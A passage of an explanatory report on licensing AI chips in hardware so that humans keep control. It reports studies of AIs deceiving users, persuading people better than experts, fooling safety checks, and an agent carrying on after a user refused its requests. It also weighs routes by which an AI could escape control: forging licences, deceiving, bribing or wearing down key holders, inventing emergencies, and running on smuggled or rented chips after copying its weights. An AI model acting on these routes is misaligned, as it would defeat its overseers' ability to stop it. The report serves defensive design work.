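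Updates are safer if they can only make the rules stricter. For example, a chip could be made with a second signature scheme in reserve and a one-time fuse that, once burned, made every licence require both signatures. An AI would gain nothing by burning the fuse, because the chip would then be harder to unlock. But people would have to know when to burn it, and an AI that had secretly broken the first scheme would have no reason to tell them. It would be better to require both signatures from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports similar advice from the review group, which recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

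### What each scheme assumes and costs

The table compares the main options for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. The signature sizes for the public-key schemes come from Cloudflare. Its elliptic-curve figure is for Ed25519, which is closely related to ECDSA. The last two options use secrets that the signers share with each block.

| Scheme | What an attacker must be unable to do | Size of the reply to one nonce | Cost on the chip | What the signers must keep |
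|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves (ECDSA) | Solve the discrete logarithm problem | 64 bytes | About 40,000 transistors per block | A private key |
| Lattices (ML-DSA-44) | Solve structured lattice problems | 2,420 bytes | A 1,312-byte public key and a larger circuit | A private key |
| Hashes (LMS) | Reverse a hash function | 1,112 bytes | A 48-byte public key and a hash circuit | A private key and a record of its use |
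| Hashes (SLH-DSA-128s) | Reverse a hash function | 7,856 bytes | A 32-byte public key and a hash circuit | A private key |
| Shared keys (AES-256) | Break AES or read the key from the chip | 16 bytes | Under 1 per cent of the chip for tens of thousands of blocks | 32 gigabytes of keys |
| Secret bits | Read the bits from the chip | 50 bits | 10,000 one-time fuses per block | 1,250 gigabytes of secrets |

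Lattice signatures would need bigger blocks. Storing a whole ML-DSA signature in a block, using ordinary on-chip memory at six transistors per bit, would take about 116,000 transistors, almost three times as many as Petrie's entire block. But 10,000 of these memories would use only about 1.5 per cent of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100, so size is not a serious obstacle.

The stronger objection is that the mathematics of lattices is less settled than that of elliptic curves. Cloudflare notes that attacks on lattices have been improving slowly, whereas the best published attacks on well-chosen elliptic curves are still no better than general-purpose search. The December discoveries may have changed that comparison, but outsiders cannot yet judge how.

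Hash-based signatures rely on a weaker assumption than other public-key schemes. They need a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, to be practically impossible to reverse. To sign a single "yes" or "no", a signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each, then reveals the first number for "yes" or the second for "no". Anyone can hash the revealed number and check that the result matches the published hash, but only the signer knows the numbers before they are revealed. Longer messages need more numbers, and each set can safely sign only one message. Practical schemes combine the hashes of many sets in a tree, with a single short public key at the top.

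Hash-based signatures suit licences well. According to Stern (2026), the NSA's approved list recommends LMS or XMSS, both hash-based schemes, for signing software and firmware. Licences are much like firmware signatures, since a few signers issue them and many chips, which may be impossible to update, have to verify them. The lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

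Hash-based signatures could remain secure even if all public-key encryption were broken. Green calls this possibility "Minicrypt", cryptographers' term for a world where some functions are hard to reverse but public-key encryption does not exist. Such functions are enough to build signatures, and a licence does not need encryption, only a signature.

An LMS key can sign only a limited number of licences. In the version in Cloudflare's comparison, each private key can make about a million signatures (2^20). If every block needed a new licence every 12 hours, the blocks on a million chips would need 23,000 signatures a second and exhaust the key in 45 seconds. The signers could instead collect requests for three minutes, combine them in another tree of hashes and sign only the top of that tree. The key would then last six years. Each licence would need about 700 extra bytes to prove that it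 belonged to the tree, and the block could check this proof with its existing hash circuit.

LMS signers must also never use the same one-time set twice, because an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge a third. Restoring an old backup is therefore risky, since the signer might reuse a set. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but by Cloudflare's figures the version in the table needs 14,000 times as much computing per signature as ML-DSA. Combining requests would make that practical too.

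Shared AES keys avoid public-key mathematics. The factory gives each block its own 256-bit key and sends the signers a copy. The signers encrypt the block's nonce with that key, then the block does the same and compares the results. The July attack on AES would be useless here even if it worked on all the rounds. It needs 2^105 chosen messages, and a block that received two licences a day for five years would reveal the encryption of only 3,650 nonces, none of them chosen by the attacker.

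The drawback is that both the chip and the signers now hold secrets. An accomplice with laboratory equipment might read a key from the chip, though that key would unlock only that one block. The signers' copy would be a much more valuable target, because anyone who stole it could license every chip. It would contain a billion keys but fit on an ordinary memory stick.

### A licence with no cryptography

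An AI that was good enough at mathematics could break any of the signature schemes. A security block contains everything it needs to recognise a valid signature, so someone who knew the design could in principle find one by trying every possibility. Signatures are secure only if there is no practical shortcut, and nobody has proved that there is none for any public-key scheme. Someone who observed a few answers computed with an AES key could likewise, in principle, find the key by searching.

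Petrie's last design avoids this by keeping the information needed for a licence away from the attacker. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in one-time fuses in each block and gives the signers a copy. When the block needs a licence, its nonce selects 50 positions, and the signers reply with the bits stored there. An attacker who has never seen any of the bits has one chance in 2^50 of guessing the 50 requested bits, however good the attacker is at mathematics.

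But every licence reveals some of the secret to anyone who can read it. Petrie therefore proposes monthly licences and allows for about 100 of them over five years. At worst, they would expose 100 × 50 = 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who had recorded every licence would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2^25, or about 34 million, possible combinations. At one guess a second, trying them all would take about 388 days.

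Petrie's estimate is too pessimistic in one way. Random selections overlap, so 100 licences would probably expose only about 39 per cent of the secret. About 30 of the next 50 bits would then be unknown, and trying all 2^30 combinations would take 34 years.

It is too optimistic in another way, because an attacker might be able to get a new nonce after every wrong guess, perhaps by restarting the chip, and would sometimes get one that selected mostly known bits. If half the secret is exposed, the attacker knows half the selected bits on average and guesses half of the rest correctly. The chance of getting any one bit right is therefore 0.75, and the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. If getting a new nonce and making a guess take one second each, the attacker would succeed after about 41 days on average. With 39 per cent exposed, it would take about four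 years.

Using more secret bits, and more of them in each licence, would easily solve the problem. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 in each licence, each guess would have about a one in three trillion chance of success even if half the secret were exposed, and the average wait for a correct guess would be about 200,000 years. A correct guess would unlock only one block for one month, whereas anyone who obtained the private key of a signature scheme could unlock every chip that accepts its signatures.

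A list of one-time passwords would be stronger and smaller. A hundred 50-bit passwords would need only 5,000 bits, and old ones would not help anyone guess the next. But the block would have to burn a fuse to record each used password. Petrie notes that the high voltage for this comes from outside the block, where an attacker might be able to cut it off.

Secret bits have two serious limitations. An accomplice might read them from the chip, as with AES keys. Monthly licences would also let an AI run for up to a month after the signers stopped, so these blocks are better as a reserve than as the main control. Shorter licences would expose the secret faster unless the factory stored many more bits.

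### Combining the schemes

Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, some of them resistant to quantum computers and some, ideally, using no cryptography. This protects the chip only if it must pass every kind of block to run. If it accepted either an ECDSA licence or a hash-based one, an AI could attack whichever was weaker. Organisations often keep an old method running beside its replacement so that older equipment still works. iTnews reports that the NSA warns against doing this after an upgrade.

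A sensible design might use hash-based signatures for the chip's ordinary licences and have AES and secret-bit blocks control other essential functions. It could also include ECDSA or ML-DSA blocks as an extra obstacle. If an AI broke elliptic curves, the chip would still stop when its ordinary licence expired. If the AI broke every signature scheme and AES, the secret-bit blocks would still stop the chip within a month.

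Combining schemes helps less if one discovery can defeat several of them. For example, ML-DSA uses a hash function internally, so a flaw in that function could affect both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme that relied on it. Designers can avoid this by choosing different hash functions, but an AI might still make progress on many kinds of problem at once, as the best models did in 2026. It is therefore better to combine ECDSA with AES, hashes or secret bits than with a second scheme that depends on a neatly structured problem.

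Each added scheme also gives the signers another secret to lose. If the chip needs all its blocks, losing the AES keys or the secret bits would stop the chip just as losing a private key would. More backups would reduce that risk but give thieves more copies to steal.

A mixture that includes hash-based signatures seems strong enough to make forgery an unattractive way to escape for today's models, and probably for AI as good as the best human mathematicians. Only the secret bits offer a guarantee against a superintelligence that does not depend on an unproved mathematical assumption, and that guarantee holds only if nobody reads the bits from the chip or copies the signers' list. None of these schemes can help if an AI persuades the signers to issue a genuine licence.

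## Could an AI get the key holders to sign?

An AI could get a genuine licence by deceiving the signers about what they are signing, persuading them that signing is right, bribing or threatening them, stealing their keys, or impersonating them. It could also send so many harmless requests that they stop reading them, and then add a dangerous one.

### Dividing a key among several people

Petrie recommends a quorum, so that no single signer can issue a licence. Each signer could have a separate private key, and the security block would count valid signatures until it had enough. This makes licences longer and gives each block more to check. Five LMS signatures, for example, would take up about 5.5 kilobytes.

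Alternatively, the signers can divide one private key among themselves through a method called secret sharing. Suppose any two of three signers should be able to sign. The key is a number, and a computer marks it as a height on the vertical axis of a graph. The computer then draws a line through that mark at a random slope and gives each signer a different point on the line. Any two signers can redraw the line from their points and see where it crosses the axis. One signer alone learns nothing about the key, because a line could run from that signer's point to any height on the axis. If five signers are required, the computer instead draws a curve that takes five points to determine.

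The chip receives one ordinary signature and needs no extra circuits. But if the signers reassemble the key to use it, whoever controls the computer they use can copy it. With elliptic curves, the signers can each compute part of the signature separately, without reassembling the key. Hash-based signatures otherwise suit licences best, but they lack the structure that makes this easy.

Petrie also wants the signers to keep their keys in hardware security modules, dedicated devices that sign messages internally and are built never to release the key. A thief who broke into the signers' computers could not copy a key from such a module. The thief could still send the module a false request, and it would sign if the request came with the right credentials. Those credentials therefore need as much protection as the key.

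### The keys to the internet's directory

A system like this already protects the domain name system, the directory that turns internet names into the numeric addresses computers use. Trust in the signed entries ultimately depends on one master key, the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps it in hardware security modules at two sites and brings people together to use it. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, there are usually four ceremonies a year, each held to approve the working keys for three months.

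Each ceremony needs at least 13 people, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. They include administrators, witnesses, an outside auditor and two people who open the safes. Three of the 13 are volunteers from outside the organisation, called cryptographic officers. A module works only with three of the seven smart cards issued for it, and IANA tries to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three cannot take part. Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* (2024), an officer's deposit box opens only with two keys. The officer has one, and the ceremony administrator, who may not enter the ceremony room without a witness, has the other.

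Each site has seven officers, and another seven people hold shares of a recovery key. These 21 people come from 17 countries, including China, Zimbabwe and the United States. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the system from these roles.

Two ceremonies were disrupted in 2020. In February, a faulty safe forced a postponement, as IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) records, and a locksmith spent two days drilling out a lock. In April, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted for them while they watched online. The board of ICANN, the body responsible for the directory, had also discussed suspending signing, but noted a "risk of widespread outages".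 The staff produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three, The Register (2020) reported, because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could take place.

These decisions were sensible for an internet directory but would be dangerous for AI licences. For one day, the staff had everything they needed to sign, and the permission they issued lasted three times as long as usual. An AI that wanted looser rules might need only an emergency, real or invented, that made stopping the chips look worse than relaxing the procedure.

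### One persuader and nine signers

Suppose a licence needs five of nine signers, and an AI has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each one. There are 126 ways to choose five signers from nine, so the chance of compromising exactly five is 126 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^4, or 0.0008. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. If the chance for each signer is 50 per cent, the AI also has a 50 per cent chance of compromising enough signers, so requiring five of nine is no safer than relying on one. If the chance for each signer is 70 per cent, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of compromising enough of them, so requiring five of nine is less safe than relying on one.

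The calculation assumes that the AI's success with one signer does not affect its chances with the others. That is unlikely if one AI is working on all nine, because it can try an argument on the first signer and improve it for the second, or attack software that they all use. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI finds an approach with a 55 per cent chance of working on each signer, and that otherwise its chance with each is only 5 per cent. The average chance of winning over a given signer is still 10 per cent, but the AI now gets a quorum about 6 per cent of the time, 70 times as often as if the signers were independent.

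Cryptocurrency companies protect large sums by requiring a quorum of key holders to sign, and thieves have repeatedly defeated these quorums. In March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins from the Ronin network, where withdrawals needed five of nine signatures. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine signing computers. The owner of a fifth had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period the previous November, and nobody had cancelled the permission. One intrusion thus gave the thieves all five signatures, and Ronin did not discover the theft for six days.

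In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that needed at least three signers (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The thieves had compromised the company that supplied Bybit's signing software. They made the theft look to the signers like a routine transfer (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*). The signers did not check the full details on their separate hardware devices (Communications of the ACM, *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*). Ten more signers with the same software and habits would probably have approved the transfer too.

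Before thieves took $285 million from the exchange Drift in April 2026, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's staff at conferences over several months and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how they then induced two of Drift's five signers to approve transactions without realising that these handed over control of the platform. Two signatures were enough, and because the transactions could be signed in advance and never expired, the thieves could use them when they were ready. Licences stored in advance on a chip would have a similar weakness.

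Investigators attributed all three thefts to North Korean groups. An AI could target every signer at once with a campaign like the one against Drift, and it would not need to pay or house agents while it waited.

Requiring more signatures makes a wrongful licence less likely but a shutdown more likely. In the table, each of nine signers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised (middle column) and the same chance of being ill, losing a key or refusing to sign (last column).

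| Signatures needed out of nine | Chance that an AI compromises enough signers | Chance that too few sign and the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 per cent | 0.0003 per cent |
| 5 | 0.09 per cent | 0.09 per cent |
| 7 | 0.0003 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 9 | 0.0000001 per cent | 61 per cent |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because decrypting the result required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost theirs, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The association then changed its rule to two out of three, according to Turner, of the news site Digit. Ronin, by contrast, raised its requirement after its theft, from five signatures to eight out of nine. It had settled for five because some of the signing computers kept falling behind.

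### How persuasive is AI?

AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal out of 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Champion debaters, who had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

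If signers gave way as often as those opponents, and independently of each other, an AI would persuade the required five out of nine about 45 per cent of the time. Signers should be harder to persuade, because they would have training and a duty to refuse, and because a licence for a dangerous AI matters more than an opinion in a survey. But AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

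The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as champion debaters they had coached. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods, and their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. A licensing body could therefore ban live conversation between signers and the AI and accept only short written requests on a fixed form. This would be safer than a slowed-down chat, in which the AI could still be as persuasive as a coached champion.

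When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline doesn't help with a licence, which takes effect at once, but it might help with lasting decisions such as a change to the rules. The signers could be required to approve such a change twice, several months apart, before it took effect.

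Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND are more hopeful about human signers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they argue that safeguards against superintelligence are feasible because even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of physics and computation. They think an AI might get around those safeguards through people, but not reliably, because persuasion may fail and each attempt risks exposing the plan. They add that requiring several people to authorize an action, or dividing a secret among them, makes the AI's task harder.

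Critics point to the "AI box" games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in the early 2000s. He played a superintelligence confined to a computer and tried to talk volunteers into releasing it, and some did. The critics accept that several guardians are better than one. But since even a human playing the AI sometimes won, they doubt that adding guardians can reduce the chance of failure almost to zero. They also say that many of RAND's proposed safeguards have already failed against human attackers.

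The risk of detection is a real obstacle for the AI, at least if it has to make several attempts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people an AI assistant for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, and secretly made it deceive them. Only 8.6 per cent noticed. If each signer had the same independent chance of noticing, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one of five deceived signers noticed. After six such attempts, the chance would be 93 per cent. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater, but only if signers report what they notice and somebody acts on it. A single report should pause any unusual approval until investigators have examined it. A superintelligence's deception might also be much harder to notice than the deception in the experiment.

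There seem to be no comparable measurements for bribery and threats. IANA publishes the names of its key holders, which lets the public judge their independence but also gives an attacker a list of targets. A licensing body would have to decide whether to do the same. It could protect signers by spreading them across countries and giving each a second code that looks like an approval but raises an alarm. Crowell & Moring advise companies to wait 24 to 72 hours between approving a major action and carrying it out. Routine licences could not wait that long, but changes to the rules could, which would give a threatened signer time to get help.

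### When approval becomes a habit

An AI may not need to persuade the signers if they have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of the actions it asks permission to take. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

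Some people give up reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach.

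People approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see what an agent has already done, but they still approve some. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. An unsafe request might send an approved recipient a harmless-looking file that the agent had built from forbidden data. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5 per cent with a full log of the agent's earlier actions, and 24.2 per cent with a summary of those actions' combined effect. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, and neither display outperformed the other when the danger depended on a chain of several steps.

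With the summary, people took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, one signer could make about 870 decisions in an eight-hour day without a break. Nine signers sharing the work, with five reading each request, could handle about 1,560 requests a day. If each signer stopped after 50 requests to stay alert, they could handle 90. If each request took an hour to understand, which seems short for a large training run, they could handle 14.

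Since a computer has to sign the ordinary licences, the quorum can concentrate on a few important decisions: the rules the computer follows, the largest training runs, and the daily renewal of the computer's authority. People seem to examine larger questions more carefully. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that its agent presented, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Signers are most likely to approve the daily renewal out of habit, because the right answer will almost always be yes. The licensing body could test them with occasional false requests that they ought to refuse, and replace those who kept approving them.

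### Signers who need AI advice

The important decisions are also the hardest to understand. A signer may have to judge a new training method or thousands of pages of code, and will probably need an AI to explain it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Adding the human testers' decisions would have raised this only to 89.6 per cent, because they caught six commands that the check missed. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result, but the difference between the check and the testers is too large to dismiss.

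Those commands were openly dangerous, however, and nobody had designed them to fool the check. When the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to fool it, the check missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. At 7 per cent, an AI that could keep trying would get through after about 14 attempts on average. AI reviewers may also believe other AIs too readily. In tests described in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an AI seeking another AI's approval got it 27 per cent of the time when it made no false claims, and at least 40 per cent of the time when it did.

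The adviser itself might mislead the signers, even without lying. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can change a decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives an idea of how far people can be steered. Its 2,012 participants each picked one of five books. Picking at random would have led 20 per cent to choose a sponsored book, but between 22.4 and 61.1 per cent did so, depending on which of the five experimental conditions they were in. Expertise may not protect signers. Li and colleagues found that technical specialists were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's method and paid less attention to its output, and that a habit of scepticism was better protection than expertise.

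The best use of an AI adviser is probably to object to requests. If it can block a request or demand closer study but can never approve one, even a dishonest adviser cannot issue a licence. It could still stay silent about a dangerous request, and signers who were used to its warnings might assume the request was safe. They should therefore use advisers from several developers and read each request before seeing any advice. They should also refuse any request they cannot explain to one another without an AI's help. This last rule would block some useful work, and more of it as AI research became harder for people to follow, but relaxing it would effectively leave the decision to the advisers.

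### Who should hold the keys?

The signers could also use the keys for their own ends, for example by threatening to withhold licences from hospitals, banks or armies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to obey. Advanced AI could replace these people, so a small group with exclusive access to it might seize a country without much support. A licensing authority could give itself that exclusive access by approving only its own chips.

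The same keys could prevent a coup if the right people held them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to advanced AI and dividing authority over it. A quorum that included a leader's rivals could stop the leader from secretly training an AI for personal use. But a high quorum also lets a minority shut down the chips. If a licence needs seven of nine signatures, any three signers can block it, and they could demand money or political concessions before they sign.

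Companies could hold the keys to their own chips, as an alternative to a national regulator or a group of states.

| Who holds the keys | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One government | It already has courts, inspectors and guards | It can put pressure on every signer, and other countries may refuse to depend on it |
| An AI company | Its staff understand the systems and can act quickly | It profits from approving its own AI, which may also help to run its computers |
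| Several countries | No single government or company can sign alone | Rivals may block one another, and decisions may be slow in an emergency |

Corporate custody of the keys is the weakest choice, because the AI may already be working inside the company that holds them. National custody is the easiest to set up and would be good enough for a country's own data centres if courts and opposition parties had some say over the signers. For the most dangerous training runs and for changes to the rules, multinational custody seems best, despite the delays.

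How the signatures are divided matters as well as how many there are. Suppose three groups of countries each appoint three signers, and a licence needs two from every group. A government that controlled all three of its group's signers still could not issue a licence. If an AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each signer, it would get enough of them about 0.002 per cent of the time. But any one group could stop the chips by refusing to sign, and if each signer were unavailable 10 per cent of the time, some group would be short of signers about 8 per cent of the time. Each group would need to appoint deputies in advance. Otherwise, in an emergency, absent signers might send their keys to the staff, as IANA's officers did in April 2020.

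## Could an AI do without the licensed chips?

An AI that could not forge a licence, or get anyone to sign one, could still move to chips that do not need one. Today no AI chip in the world needs one. What share of chips could be brought under licensing depends less on the quality of the mechanism than on who makes chips, who already owns them, and what governments can require of makers and owners.

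The answer also depends on what the AI is trying to do, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a scheme covered 95 per cent of the world's computing power, the rest might be too scattered for a secret training run, but an AI that had copied its own weights out of a data centre would still have plenty of chips to run on.

### Chips outside the scheme

The largest gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world's stock at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 22 million NVIDIA H100s. A firmware update could bring some of these chips into a licensing scheme, provided they had the features that Petrie's firmware design needs and their owners installed the update. Owners who refused could keep using their chips without a license.

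A scheme limited to NVIDIA would also miss its competitors' chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had as much computing power as two million H100s. American law could reach these companies, but not Chinese makers such as Huawei. China has acquired about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

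Huawei is still well behind. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the company expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering, but an AI that was good at programming might be able to do the extra work.

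The licensing designs are for data-centre accelerators, but gaming computers, laptops and phones can run AI too. If an AI took over a million gaming computers, each with a twentieth of the power of an H100, their combined computing power would equal that of 50,000 H100s. However, slow home internet connections would make it hard for these machines to work as one cluster. Extending licences to consumer devices would bring them under the same control, but few governments would want to defend making people's phones depend on official permission.

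### How many chips have smugglers taken?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and compares their total computing power to that of one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's own figure is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Because many of the chips were newer than the H100, they were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or 3 per cent of the world's stock.

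Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with indictments and news reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, most of them in two cases. The researchers allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and assumed authorities and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave about 700,000.

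Both methods rely on guesses about undetected smuggling, so their rough agreement is only partly reassuring. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA hardware in China, which could mean up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis published its estimate in November 2026, so it may include chips that arrived after Epoch AI's count ended.

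Smuggling would matter less if the chips had needed licences from the start. A smuggled chip with Petrie's security blocks would stop when its allowance ran out, unless the buyer could trick the signers into renewing it. But the chips that have already reached China have no such blocks, and their owners are unlikely to install a firmware update that adds a licence check. Those chips will probably stay outside any licensing scheme for as long as they work.

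The smuggled chips are enough for a great deal of AI. If each copy of a large model ran on 100 chips, 466,000 chips could run more than 4,600 copies. Training would be harder because the chips are spread among many owners. But someone who gathered a twentieth of the smuggled computing power, or 33,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months, assuming each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

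An AI could rent chips instead of buying or stealing them. Chinese companies already rent NVIDIA chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, often legally. As the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". An AI with money and a false identity could log in to an unlicensed data centre in the same way. Licences would help, because a chip that requires one does so wherever the customer is, but the signers would still have to find out who the customer was.

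### What American law requires

No US law requires a chip to have permission to compute. Export controls limit which chips companies may send to which countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms' remote access to large clusters, according to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require a way of locating advanced chips sent abroad, or of monitoring inventories, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place.

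The act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the act had changed very little. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the same day that negotiations were continuing and that the text might appear over the weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). As of 5 December, no final text appears to be public.

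The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March is the best guide to the bill's details. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main deadlines. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would also have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and another two to require them if it chose to. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones until the end of 2030.

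Rehman rightly objects that periodic inspections give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro smuggled chips and passed audits without moving the real ones back, by using substitute servers and switching identification labels.

The act also covers only chips in foreign countries, while 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. Even if Congress turned the location check into an off-switch, it would apply to at most 28 per cent of that computing power, and not to the data centres where American companies run their most capable models.

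### The industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued that the technology needed years of further review and should first be proven at "global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the act, replied that nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it, and that working prototypes already existed on the H100.

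NVIDIA's engineers seem to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is second-hand, and he supports the bill. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, and NVIDIA's later decision to require its own tracking tool at some overseas cloud companies makes his account easier to believe. The company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News reports.

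The best way to locate a chip remotely is probably to time its replies. A trusted server sends a signal, the chip answers, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Jacob Feldgoise and two Georgetown colleagues compared this method with others, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspections were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips than timed signals did for the same money.

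Location checks would let the signers in a licensing scheme confirm which chips were where they should be, and would let the authorities find an unlicensed chip and cut its power. But whoever controls such a chip can stop it from responding, and investigators would then know that something was wrong but not where the chip was.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster planned a bill to track chips and to prevent those without proper export licences from starting up. The Chip Security Act contains only the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. That would come much closer to hardware-enabled authorization. To support human control of AI, the bill would also have to require regular licence renewals, because otherwise a chip that stayed connected could run indefinitely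 on one licence. It would also have to cover chips inside the United States.

### How long would coverage take?

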